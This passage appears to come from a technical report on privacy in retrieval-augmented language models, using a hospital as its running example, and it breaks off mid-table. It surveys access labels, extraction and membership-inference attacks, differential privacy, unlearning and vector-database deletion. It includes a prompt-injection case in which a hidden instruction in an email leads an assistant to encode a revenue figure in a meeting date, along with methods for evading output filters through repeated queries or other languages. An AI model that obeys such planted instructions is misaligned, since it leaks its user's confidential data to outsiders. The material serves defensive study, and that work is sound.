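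Checking permissions after the model has read everything is the riskiest approach. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested systems in which a model writes an answer from text of mixed sensitivity and a second pass then removes what the user shouldn't see. On one test set, Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, leaked protected information in 46.5% of cases when it only had instructions about what to disclose. Using the same model as a filter reduced this to 33.8%, and using the stronger GPT-5.1 reduced it to 10.4%. Training the model to follow disclosure rules worked best, at 6.3%. Even that rate would be too high for psychiatric notes at a hospital that handles thousands of questions a day. The hospital can avoid this risk by leaving those notes out of the prompt when the user may not read them.

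*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce permissions on stored passages:

- Metadata filtering attaches the permissions to each passage and applies them during the search. Most vector databases support it, but a change of policy may mean updating every passage.
- Namespace separation keeps a separate collection for each group. It isolates data best but multiplies storage and administration.
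- Post-retrieval filtering removes forbidden passages after the search. The text rates it insufficient alone.

In its worked example, an insurance company combines all three. It filters most documents by metadata, keeps the most restricted ones in separate collections and applies a final filter as a backup. This would suit the hospital too. Psychiatric notes could have their own collection and index, so they couldn't affect other staff's searches. The final filter does no harm if the earlier steps have already removed everything the user may not read.

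### Wrong labels

The proof assumes that the labels are correct, and in large organisations they often aren't. Microsoft says its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant shows employees only what they already have permission to view. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that these permissions are often much broader than the employer intended. The causes include company-wide sites, links that anyone can open and group permissions that nobody has checked for years. Microsoft lists such oversharing among the most common risks for companies that adopt Copilot.

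A system can fully satisfy non-interference in this situation, because the label on a redundancy plan may mistakenly include the employee who is about to lose a job. Such mistakes matter more when employees use an assistant. Finding the file used to take hours of searching, and few people bothered, but an assistant may retrieve it in response to an innocent question. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to the wrong employees. Zenity sells protection against this, and Bargury gave no figures.

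In a different Copilot failure in early 2026, a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in users' own sent and draft folders, even though their companies had configured Copilot not to process them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January and the first fixes to early February. Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* reports that Microsoft maintained no unauthorised access occurred. If so, the limits on what each user could read still worked, but Copilot processed emails that companies had excluded.

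Some developers try to make up for missing labels by having a model judge what each user should see. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, an AI filter based on users' roles scored 0.89 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken blocks, where 1 is perfect, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Liu and colleagues also report that some systems became vulnerable when 5% to 10% of their labels were randomly wrong.

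Even correct labels go out of date. Wutschitz and colleagues assume that changes take effect at once, but a retrieval system usually keeps its own copy of the permissions. If Bob leaves the psychiatric ward on Monday and the index updates on Friday, he can query the ward's notes for four more days. The hospital can shorten this gap by checking the live records system just before adding a passage to the prompt.

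Labels that control who may read a document don't keep false or malicious documents out of the store, so a system also needs integrity labels, which record how much each document can be trusted.

### Several people in one conversation

Most access checks cover only the person who types the question, but other people may see the answer. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob, and the assistant searches everything she may read. Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and encode the figure in the reply. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd in the draft and sends it.

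Alice was allowed to see the revenue figure, so the assistant didn't violate her permissions. Its mistake was to treat her as the only reader when the answer was also going to Bob. With U = {Alice, Bob}, the revenue document is not in D_U, so the system can't retrieve it and the hidden instruction can't make the system reveal the figure. Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters for malicious instructions or sensitive words can't offer the same certainty, because an honest manager might ask for the same figure and "7 May" looks harmless.

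This rule limits what the assistant can help Alice write, because people often send emails to tell someone something they don't yet know. If Bob works for another organisation, he and Alice may share almost no documents. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let Alice approve exceptions. She needs to know which documents the assistant would use and approve them before it reads them. Their example shows that approving the finished draft isn't enough, because she can't see what it encodes.

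In a hospital case conference, Alice, Bob and Charlie might share one assistant. All three may read the timetable, but only Alice and Bob may read the medication chart. When all three are present, the assistant may use only the timetable. If Alice and Bob begin without Charlie, it may also use the chart, and its answers may repeat the chart's contents. When Charlie joins, limiting new searches to the timetable is not enough, because the earlier answers are still in the conversation. The system has to label each answer with the people who may read all of its sources, and hide the answers based on the chart from Charlie. It also has to remove those answers from the model's prompt, or the next reply could repeat them.

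## What outsiders can extract by querying the datastore

Security labels offer no protection when anyone may query the whole store. A hospital would have this problem if the assistant on its public website could search patients' notes. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of system and found that a private datastore of emails leaked about as much as a model fine-tuned on the same emails. Later defences can stop a system from repeating stored text word for word, but users can often still learn the facts in it.

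### The experiment with Enron emails

Huang and colleagues treated about 500,000 Enron emails as a company's private data and GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, as the public model. The company could fine-tune GPT-2 on the emails, put them in a kNN-LM datastore, or do both. The attacker could send text to the system and see its outputs and their probabilities, but had no direct access to the weights or the datastore.

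The measure of identifier leakage was how many of the emails' phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses appeared in the attacker's 1,000 highest-ranked outputs. For longer passages, the measure was how many of a second attack's 5,000 highest-ranked outputs scored above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for wording shared with a private email.

| | Perplexity | Phone numbers | Email addresses | Web addresses | All identifiers | Long passages |
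|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 30.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 20.6 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 28 | 620 |
| GPT-2 with private store | 18.4 | 11 | 16 | 8 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with private store | 16.1 | 25 | 23 | 6 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues reported the same figures in their first preprint. They concluded that a private store is a greater privacy risk than fine-tuning, but the evidence is mixed. The store leaked seven more identifiers than the fine-tuned model, five of them web addresses, but about 5% fewer long passages. The counts also have no error margins. The emails contained 3,775 different identifiers, and the attack extracted at most 1.4% of them from any one system.

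A second test, which appears only in the published version, gave the opposite result. With 4,500 medical transcripts as the private data, the attack recovered 769 passages from the fine-tuned model and 122 from the public model with a private store. The model with the store also made better predictions, with a perplexity of 9.7 against 12.0 for the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues write that this test supports their main finding, but in it the fine-tuned model leaked about six times as many passages.

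In both tests, the system leaked most when the private text was in the weights as well as the store. Removing the transcripts from the weights reduced the number of recovered passages from 812 to 122, but removing the emails reduced it only from 656 to 591.

### Why a store can leak exact text

A model often fails to memorise text that appears only once in its training data, but a datastore keeps every token of every document, including a phone number that occurs in a single email. Once the system adds a token from a stored passage to its output, the output resembles that passage more closely, so the next search will probably find the same passage again.

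Suppose a fine-tuned model has partly memorized a ten-digit phone number and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.3. It will produce the whole number about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). If a datastore gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 and has an equal share in the prediction, the combined probability of each correct digit is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the whole number appears about six times in a thousand (0.6¹⁰). Software that always picks the most probable token would print the full number, because no other digit can have a probability above 0.4.

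Leakage also depends on the retrieval settings. Huang and colleagues found that giving the datastore a larger share in the model's output improved predictions but leaked more identifiers. Retrieving more neighbours improved predictions and reduced leakage, because each stored entry then had less influence. They considered shares of up to 0.5, which is less than SILO apparently used for hospital notes.

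With retrieval in context, the whole passage is already in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it rather than rebuild it token by token. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, attacked both a kNN-LM and retrieval in context, using GPT-2 and the Enron emails. The kNN-LM leaked 13 identifiers and retrieval in context leaked 217, although the kNN-LM's datastore apparently had only a tenth of the weight in each prediction.

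### Removing identifiers

The simplest defence is to remove identifiers before storing the text. Huang and colleagues replaced each identifier with an end-of-text marker, a fixed dummy value or a random identifier of the same type from public text. When they used the cleaned emails both in the datastore and to fine-tune GPT-2, the attack recovered no identifiers. Perplexity rose from 16.1 to 16.8 with the marker, 16.5 with dummy values and 16.4 with public identifiers.

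Using separate encoders reduced this loss in prediction quality further. One model encoded the stored text, and another encoded the user's text and made the predictions. When only the predicting model had been trained on cleaned emails, perplexity was 16.2 to 16.3 and the attack recovered at most one identifier. The attack recovered 16 to 23 identifiers when only the stored-text encoder had been trained on cleaned emails. The predicting model matters more because whatever it has memorised can appear directly in the output.

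These counts come from the top 5,000 outputs according to the published paper, but from the top 1,000 according to the preprint. The preprint is probably right, because the uncleaned system leaked 54 identifiers here, the same number as in the main experiment, which used 1,000 outputs.

Like the filters that developers use on training text, this defence misses private details in ordinary prose. Names are harder to remove than strings with a fixed format. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, a newer anonymisation method reduced a leakage score from 0.23 to 0.17 on medical conversations and from 0.63 to 0.33 on questions about the Enron emails. Removing such details can also reduce search recall by up to 35%, because a search for a person's name can't match a note that no longer contains it. Clinicians need those names, so a hospital would have to keep the full notes for its staff and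 make a separate, cleaned copy for anyone else.

### Using a public store

Huang and colleagues also looked for a defence that doesn't depend on detecting private details. They filled the datastore with Wikipedia text instead of emails and varied which models had trained on the emails.

| Store | Model that encodes stored text | Model that predicts | Perplexity | Long passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
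| Emails | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 16.1 | 656 |
| None | n/a | fine-tuned | 20.6 | 620 |
| Wikipedia | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 21.5 | 561 |
| Wikipedia | public | fine-tuned | 22.9 | 451 |
| Wikipedia | fine-tuned | public | 31.6 | 54 |
| Wikipedia | public | public | 33.6 | 0 |
| None | n/a | public | 30.3 | 0 |

A public datastore does little to reduce leakage if the model making the predictions was fine-tuned on the emails. Huang and colleagues recommend encoding the stored text with the fine-tuned model and predicting with the public one, which cut the number of recovered passages by 92%. They describe the loss in prediction quality as slight, but the public GPT-2 with no datastore predicts the emails better (a perplexity of 30.3 against 31.6) and leaks nothing, so the Wikipedia datastore evidently does little to help predict them.

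The researchers also fine-tuned the model on a mixture of public and private text. In one version, perplexity rose 31%, from 16.1 to 21.1. The paper's conclusion puts this increase at 24.1%, apparently by mistake, since that figure is the drop in recovered passages in another version.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy didn't prevent extraction either. With ε = 10 and the emails still in the store, the attack recovered 44 identifiers and 651 passages, compared with 54 and 656 without differential privacy. Private training limits leakage from the weights but doesn't protect text in the store.

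### Newer attacks and defences

Research on these leaks has grown quickly since 2023, mostly on systems that add retrieved passages to the model's prompt. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers and found that few specify exactly which kind of leakage they address. Text can leak from the stored data, the retrieved passages or users' own prompts, among other places, and a defence at one point may not protect another. For example, encrypting the database doesn't stop the model from quoting a passage it has retrieved.

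*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences under the same conditions. The datastores held medical questions and answers, Enron emails, Harry Potter text or encyclopaedia entries about Pokémon.

- Screening: A language model checks each question and rejects those that seem intended to extract data. This blocked most attacks but failed against one that used ordinary-looking questions.
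- Instructions: The system tells the model not to reveal private text. This also worked against most attacks, and again did least against the ordinary-looking questions.
- Summaries: The model has to summarise the retrieved text instead of repeating it. This reduced copying in every attack.
- Similarity threshold: The system discards passages that don't closely match the question. This gave the strongest protection, because many attacks used unnatural text that matched nothing well.

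With a similarity threshold of 0.3, the two attacks that used natural language still retrieved much of what they had before. At 0.5 or above, nearly every attack failed, but so did many legitimate searches. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, a threshold reduced copying but lowered an answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13.

The ordinary-looking questions had a drawback for the attacker, since the system tended to paraphrase the stored text when answering them. This helps a publisher worried about copied prose, but it helps a hospital less, because a paraphrase can still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

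Qi and colleagues also found that access to the system's encoder mattered only for some attacks. The attack that explored an unprotected store most widely did much worse when the attacker's encoder differed from the system's. Attacks in natural language worked about equally well either way, so keeping the encoder secret is a weak defence. Better language models can make extraction easier. Commercial OpenAI models reproduced more retrieved text than smaller open models, probably because they follow instructions more reliably.

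A filter may also work in only some languages. Liu and colleagues cite a system that used screening to block extraction attempts in English but leaked in 7.5% of cases in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

### Blocking quotations but not facts

Liu and colleagues tested whether a system that can't quote a document still reveals the document's contents. They built a store of 192 Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, wrote three questions about each document, and hid the questions from the attacker. An output filter removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document. The attacker could send three queries and adapt each one to the previous answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, in the 40 cases where the search found the target document.

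| | Copied 20 tokens or more | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, three queries | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Filter, one query | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Filter, two queries | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Filter, three queries | 0.0% | 48.3% |

The filter stopped all the long copying but only about a fifth of the fact recovery. A test with one query would have made the filter look almost perfect, and 51 of the 118 studies in Liu and colleagues' survey allowed the attacker only one. The 48.3% is imprecise because there were so few cases (95% interval 37% to 61%), but even the low end is far above the result for one query.

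Some of these facts may have come from the model's weights. With the filter on, the attacker recovered 63% of the facts from Wikipedia articles, whose content language models learn well, but only 24% from scientific papers. Separately, Qwen3-8B correctly answered about 24% of ordinary questions about similar documents without seeing any text. The datastore still appears to have been the main source, because removing the target document lowered fact recovery by 43 percentage points in another test with no filter and up to seven queries.

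Adding an access filter that removed documents the user could not read at all reduced fact recovery from 48.3% to 22.5%. The user could ask about some of the remaining documents but not quote them. This rule is reasonable for a licensed textbook but makes little sense for a patient's notes, where the facts themselves need protecting.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out from a system's answers whether a particular record is in the datastore. The attacker already has the record, or knows a lot about it, and looks for signs that the datastore contains it, such as unusually precise answers or high probabilities for its wording. A match in a general hospital's datastore might reveal only that someone was once a patient, but a match in an HIV clinic's could reveal a diagnosis.

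A datastore makes it easier to detect whether a system holds a particular record, because one record can visibly change an answer. Yao and colleagues tested an existing attack on records that were in the store. It detected 28% of the Enron emails, 84% of a set of web pages, 91% of a set of Wikipedia-based records and 99.6% of European human rights cases. Without a store, it never detected more than 0.6%.

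Copyright owners can use the same method to check whether someone has put their work in a datastore, but the signal can be fragile. Liu and colleagues cite an audit method whose score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell to 0.80 when the system paraphrased its answers.

Membership inference is also the attack that differential privacy limits most directly. If the guarantee covers a record, then for any test the attacker uses:

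detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

The detection rate is the share of stored records that the test reports as present, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent records that it reports as present. At a 1% false-alarm rate and with negligible δ, ε = 1 limits detection to 2.7% of stored records, while ε = 5 sets almost no limit.

### Differentially private retrieval

One way to give this guarantee for a datastore is voting:

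1. The operator divides the documents into groups, for example 50, and keeps all of a patient's notes in the same group.
2. For each group, the system retrieves relevant passages and the model proposes the next token.
3. The system counts the proposals as votes. One patient's notes can change only one group's vote.
4. The system adds random noise to each count and outputs the token with the highest total.
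5. It adds that token to the answer and repeats the process for the next one.

Suppose a member of the public asks which drug the hospital's patients usually take to prevent a stroke. If 31 groups vote for warfarin, 12 for aspirin and 7 for other drugs, removing one patient might change the leading counts to 30 and 13. Adding random noise of a few votes to each count hides that difference, and warfarin still wins nearly every time.

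Suppose someone asks for one patient's phone number. Only one group contains it, so the correct number gets at most one vote and almost always loses. The same would happen if that patient's doctor asked about a lithium dose. Private voting can report patterns shared by many patients, but by design it can't reliably report a fact found in only one patient's notes. It might suit a public website, but it would be useless for the hospital's main purpose.

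### How repeated queries use up the budget

Every noisy vote reveals a little, and an attacker can average out the noise by repeating the query. The operator therefore sets a total limit on ε, called the privacy budget, and subtracts the ε used by each vote. Under the simplest accounting rule, these values add up. If each token uses ε = 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens uses 10, and 100 such answers use 1,000, which is too large to guarantee any useful privacy.

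Operators can save some of this privacy budget. A method by Koga and colleagues uses it mainly on the tokens for which the private documents change the model's answer, and relies on the model's own prediction elsewhere. Private-RAG, by Liu and colleagues, keeps a separate budget for each document, so a question about heart drugs need not use up the budget of a dermatology note. It answered hundreds of queries with a total ε of about 10, whereas adding up the ε of each query would have required about 1,000.

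Private-RAG permanently stops retrieving a document once its privacy budget is used up, so the most useful documents are likely to become unavailable first. The privacy guarantee also depends on what the operator counts as one record. If each budget protects a single note, a patient with 40 notes has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

### Recent results

Yao and colleagues compared Koga and colleagues' voting method with one that adds noise to the embeddings. They also tested their own defence, random projection, which has no formal guarantee. It multiplies every embedding by the same secret random matrix, which shortens the vectors but roughly preserves which ones are close together. The table shows results for retrieval in context. The answer score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

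| | Enron identifiers leaked | Court cases: answer score | Court cases: leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no store | 0 | 90.2 | 2.0% |
| Store with no protection | 217 | 97.3 | 21.3% |
| Private voting, ε = 1 | 0 | 88.4 | 2.8% |
| Private voting, ε = 10 | 0 | 93.5 | 2.9% |
| Private voting, ε = 20 | 9 | 94.3 | 3.3% |
| Noisy embeddings, ε = 1 | 0 | 85.3 | 25.4% |
| Noisy embeddings, ε = 10 | 8 | 86.4 | 17.1% |
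| Random projection | 3 | 95.4 | 2.1% |

With Qwen3-4B on human rights cases, private voting blocked nearly all the leakage, but at the strict setting of ε = 1 the system answered slightly worse than a model with no store. At ε = 10 it kept a little under half of the store's benefit. With a smaller Llama model, voting lowered the score from 97.2 to below 44 at every setting. In a kNN-LM test on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, an ordinary store raised the share of exactly correct answers from 7.5% to 12.5%, but private voting never exceeded 7.5%.

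Voting is also slow because the model has to run once per group for every token. With 50 groups, an answer took 259 seconds on average, compared with 8 seconds for ordinary retrieval.

Random projection looks much better, with little loss of quality and no added delay per token, but it is hard to see why it should work so well. It changes which passages the system retrieves, and those passages still contain private text that the model can copy. One result also casts doubt on the measurements. In attacks with up to 200 queries, two methods recovered 60% and 75% of the stored text blocks from an unprotected kNN-LM, but only 3% and 0% with random projection. They recovered 30% and 37% from a model with no store at all, presumably because it had memorised the Wikipedia articles. Changing the search can't remove text from the model's weights, so something else must have lowered the recovery rate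 below that level. A hospital should wait for independent tests before relying on this defence for patients' notes.

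## Deleting a person's data

The defences in the previous section limit what people can extract from records that are still in a datastore. A patient may instead ask the hospital to delete their notes. How completely it can do this depends on whether the notes are only in a datastore or also in a model's weights, and on which copies remain in the hospital's files and backups.

### The guarantee

Let W be the model's weights, D the datastore and r one patient's record. Write F(x, W, D) for the probabilities of the system's possible answers to question x. If the hospital adds r to the store and later removes it, then

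F(x, W, (D ∪ {r}) ∖ {r}) = F(x, W, D)

where ∪ means adding to a set and ∖ means removing from it. The system gives every answer with the same probability as if the hospital had never stored the record. This holds because removing r exactly undoes adding it, provided that r wasn't already in D and that W doesn't depend on r. No comparably simple operation undoes a training run.

As with secrecy between users, the deletion guarantee is exact only if the shared parts of the system don't depend on the deleted record. The shared parts include the encoder, the index's cluster centres and settings such as the temperature.

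Min and colleagues make a narrower claim for SILO, that data removed from the store can't contribute to any later prediction. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for erasure, which requires search results to be statistically indistinguishable from those of a system that never held the record. An index can meet SILO's standard without meeting the stricter one. For example, adding a vector to an HNSW graph changes the links between its neighbours, and those changes may remain after the vector is deleted. Later searches may then take a different route and find slightly different records. Software that compares each query with every stored vector has no such links, so it meets the stricter standard automatically.

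### Retraining without the record

For a trained model, the equivalent standard is exact unlearning, which requires the model to match one trained without the record. The surest method is to retrain from scratch, which *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes as prohibitively costly for large language models. A hospital that had only fine-tuned an existing model could repeat just the fine-tuning, but it would have to do so for every request or batch of requests.

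Developers can reduce the work of deletion by dividing the data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. A deletion then affects only one shard. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) points out that every request still invalidates a model, and that smaller shards leave each model with less training data.

A method developed at Meta resembles a datastore. It has a small fixed part that holds the overall structure and an editable part that holds running totals. To delete a record, the software subtracts it from those totals. With 0.5% of deletions expected to require a full rebuild, the method came within two percentage points of sharded training on 11 of 15 tasks. These were prediction tasks on images, text and tables, so the results don't show that the method would work for a model that writes text.

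Even exact retraining doesn't protect a deleted record from someone who kept the old model. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares the models before and after a deletion. Tokens that the old model favours more strongly than the new model does are likely to come from the deleted text, so the attack raises their probability. The attacker starts with the first half of each deleted passage and tries to reproduce the rest exactly. The table shows how often this succeeded on MUSE, a set of news articles and books for testing unlearning.

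| | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model alone | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model alone | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models together | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Retraining worked well against anyone who had only the new model. But the deletion gave people with the old model an extra clue about what to look for, and a developer can't recall weights that others have already downloaded.

### Whether unlearned text comes back

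Machine unlearning takes much less computation than full retraining because it adjusts the existing weights. Most methods make the chosen text less probable and are designed to preserve the model's other abilities. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested five existing methods and their own, called PARS, on a Llama 2 7B model trained on news articles. They gave the model the opening of each article it was supposed to forget and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuation matched the real one. They then briefly retrained each model on a small part of the forgotten text and tested it again.

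| | After unlearning | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 56.3 | n/a |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Four methods reduced the score almost to zero, but it rose sharply again in every case. Two models ended above the original model's score of 56.3, so they must have learned some of the text from the extra training. The last column therefore probably overstates how much of the text survived unlearning.

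Reisizadeh and colleagues also recovered forgotten facts without retraining the models, by training small decoders to turn the models' internal vectors into text. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model unlearned with NPO wrongly answered 2004. A decoder reading one of its later layers produced the correct year, 2005, so unlearning had changed the model's answer without removing the information.

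Both of these tests require access to the weights, so an outsider couldn't run them on a model that the hospital keeps on its own machines, but asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't require that access. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that leakage from unlearned models rises sharply as a user samples more answers to the same question. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured a leakage score, based on 64 sampled answers, of 96.4 for the original news model and between 80.6 and 93.2 after unlearning. *Leak@k* also introduces a method that leaked almost nothing in 128 attempts on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, so repeated sampling doesn't defeat every unlearning method.

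Compression can also undo unlearning. Operators often round each of a model's weights to 4 bits to save memory. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge before rounding and about 54% after. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) offers an explanation. In a model with eight billion parameters, unlearning changes each weight by only about 0.000001, while the 4-bit values are about 0.0008 apart, so most weights round to the same value as before unlearning.

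The compression problem looks fixable. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) found that rounding to 8 bits did no harm. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised word-for-word recall of news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8 and didn't raise recall of books. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery after rounding, though 4-bit rounding made the model somewhat less useful.

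Fine-tuning is harder for unlearning to withstand. Xu and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open model, to make it forget research abstracts and code. One method reduced accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on its settings, and a single round of fine-tuning on that text restored it to about 77%. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also revived forgotten material, but more slowly. In one case, forgetting seemed permanent and did not damage the rest of the model, so lasting unlearning may be possible. But a hospital would receive deletion requests one after another, and they found that repeated unlearning could make a model much worse overall.

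The evidence shows that a good score immediately after unlearning is a weak sign of deletion, though unlearning may not always fail. With a datastore, the hospital doesn't need to test whether the weights have forgotten the record, because they never depended on it.

### SILO's opt-out test

Min and colleagues presented their Harry Potter test as evidence that an author could opt out of SILO. For each novel tested, they measured perplexity with and without the other six in the datastore. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six, 16.5 without them and 17.4 with no datastore. Removing the other six raised perplexity for every book, by 2.2 to 4.3 points.

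In this test, SILO's datastore lowered perplexity on the novel by 4.5 points. The six related books accounted for 3.6 of those points, or 80%, and other authors' books accounted for the remaining 0.9.

The experiment by Min and colleagues doesn't test erasure of the novel being predicted, because that novel was never in the store. They also compared a store that held the other novels with one that didn't, instead of deleting books from a single store. A direct test would add a novel, delete it and check that the predictions match those of a store that never held it.

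Similar documents left in the datastore can still help SILO predict a deleted one. If an author withdrew one novel but left six in the store, SILO would predict the withdrawn novel much better than it could without the other six. Similarly, a patient's deleted notes could be easier to guess if the hospital still holds notes about the patient's close relatives.

### Following one request through the system

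Suppose a former patient, Dana, asks the hospital to delete her notes. The hospital has to delete them first from the folder or database that feeds the datastore, or the next update will load them again.

The hospital then has to find every entry that came from those notes. With in-context retrieval, one note may produce several overlapping passages, each with its own vector. In a kNN-LM, a 500-token note produces 500 entries. The hospital can find them reliably only if each entry includes the identifier of its source note, because a search for Dana's name would miss passages that call her "the patient".

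Duplicates are harder to delete. Clinicians copy text from one note to the next and send letters to other departments, so the same paragraph may be in several files. Some systems leave near-copies out of the store, but deleting a record can then let in one that it had kept out. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) describes this problem in training sets built with a rule under which an earlier record blocks later ones that resemble it. If the hospital used this rule for its datastore, deleting Dana's discharge letter could cause the software to add a near-copy at the next update.

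The operator must keep some of the excluded near-copies to reproduce exactly what the system would have contained without a record. Jayraj and colleagues show that which near-copies to keep depends on how many future deletions the operator promises to support. Exact deletion can therefore require the operator to hold more data. In Dana's case, the hospital should delete the near-copies too, since they are also about her.

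Caches and logs hold further copies. A cache may store answers to common questions, and if the system adds retrieved passages to the prompt, a log of prompts contains whole passages from the notes. Staff may also have saved conversations in which the assistant described Dana's treatment. If the hospital uses a commercial model over the internet, the provider may keep its own logs.

Backups made before the deletion still contain Dana's notes. If the hospital restores one after a fault, the notes will return unless the hospital has kept a list of deletions and applies them again. The list should contain only record identifiers, so that it doesn't become another file of information about her.

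Finally, other people's documents may mention Dana. Her brother's notes might record her hereditary illness, and a ward handover sheet might list her with nine other patients. The hospital can't delete these documents without losing information about the other patients. It would have to find the mentions of Dana, some of which may not include her name, then edit those sentences and compute new vectors for the edited passages. The law may or may not require each of these steps.

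### What soft deletion leaves on disk

Most vector databases handle a delete command by soft deletion, which marks the record as deleted but leaves its vector in the index. *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares soft deletion with two alternatives on HNSW graphs. Physical deletion removes the vector and every link to it, and rebuilding creates a new graph from the remaining vectors. Soft deletion was the fastest, but search accuracy declined with repeated updates. Physical deletion also reduced accuracy, which then stabilized. Rebuilding gave the best search performance but was slow when deletions came often and in small batches.

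In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) examined what soft deletion leaves in storage. They put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into a Chroma database, soft-deleted 500 of them and read the index file directly. All 500 vectors were still there and almost identical to the originals. The HNSW index they tested in the Faiss library has no delete function, so its deleted vectors also survived. They couldn't extract vectors from a third product, Weaviate, but its files grew after the deletion.

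They then used embedding inversion to turn the vectors back into text. The software, Vec2Text, generates a text, compares its embedding with the target vector and revises it, repeating the process several times. From 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. To check that the information came from the deleted vectors, Chakraborttii and colleagues tested 50 records containing names or other details found nowhere in the remaining data. They recovered at least one such detail from nine of the records.

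Inversion recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes in MIMIC-III. The overlap with the original text was below 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match, probably because the inversion software was trained on text very unlike clinical shorthand. Further training on medical text raised the score to 0.077, so a determined attacker could do better. Inversion recovered more from 1,000 artificial clinical records, including 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but these records were simpler than real notes. It never recovered dates of birth or medical record numbers.

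The attacker needs a copy of the raw index files, for example from a dishonest administrator, a badly configured cloud account or a stolen backup. They don't need the database's search interface or the original text. Anyone with these files could also attack the vectors of every current patient, so soft deletion mainly extends the risk to people who believe their data has been deleted.

Chakraborttii and colleagues also argue that the attacker doesn't need to know which encoder produced the vectors, but their evidence is weak. They showed that the recovered text was similar to the original when measured with several other encoders, which doesn't show that those encoders' vectors can be inverted. When they tried OpenAI embeddings, the overlap score was only 0.020. With a kNN-LM store, though, an attacker may not need to invert the vectors, because the stored tokens themselves make up the text.

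### Searching past deleted records

Soft-deleted vectors can also remain part of every search. In *Beyond Output Filtering*, Culatana and Li (2026) audited an unmodified version of Faiss with 114,516 vectors, 70% of which they had deleted. The software computed 1,535,152 distances both with no filter and with its built-in filter for deleted records. The filter kept every deleted record out of the results, but only after the search had compared the query with deleted vectors, which happened in all 100 searches they sampled.

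Culatana and Li acknowledge that someone using the system can't exploit this, because the results contain no deleted records. But it matters to an auditor checking whether the hospital's software still processes Dana's data, because testing only the search results would not reveal that it does.

It is less clear how much deleted records affect which other records a search finds. Mukkuzhi and colleagues made 270 deletions across several databases, and no deleted record appeared in later results. They also measured how far the average of the top five vectors moved after a deletion, and interpreted this movement as the deleted record's lasting influence. But the deleted record had been the top result, so the average would have moved even if the deletion had left no trace. Rebuilding the index without the record gave the same figure, 0.1522, which suggests that the measure doesn't detect traces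 in the index's graph.

The experiment does show that someone who saved earlier results can often tell that something has been deleted. With five queries, Mukkuzhi and colleagues detected a deletion 61.1% of the time. Like the attack on retrained models, this method relies on comparing the system before and after the deletion.

### Remedies and their costs

The table compares soft deletion with three stronger remedies. The timings are from Chakraborttii and colleagues, who deleted 500 vectors. The remedy in the last row is from Culatana and Li.

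| Remedy | What it achieves | Measured cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | Hides the record from results | Almost none | The vector and its links |
| Rebuilding the index | Creates an index without the record | 2.25 seconds | Old index files and backups |
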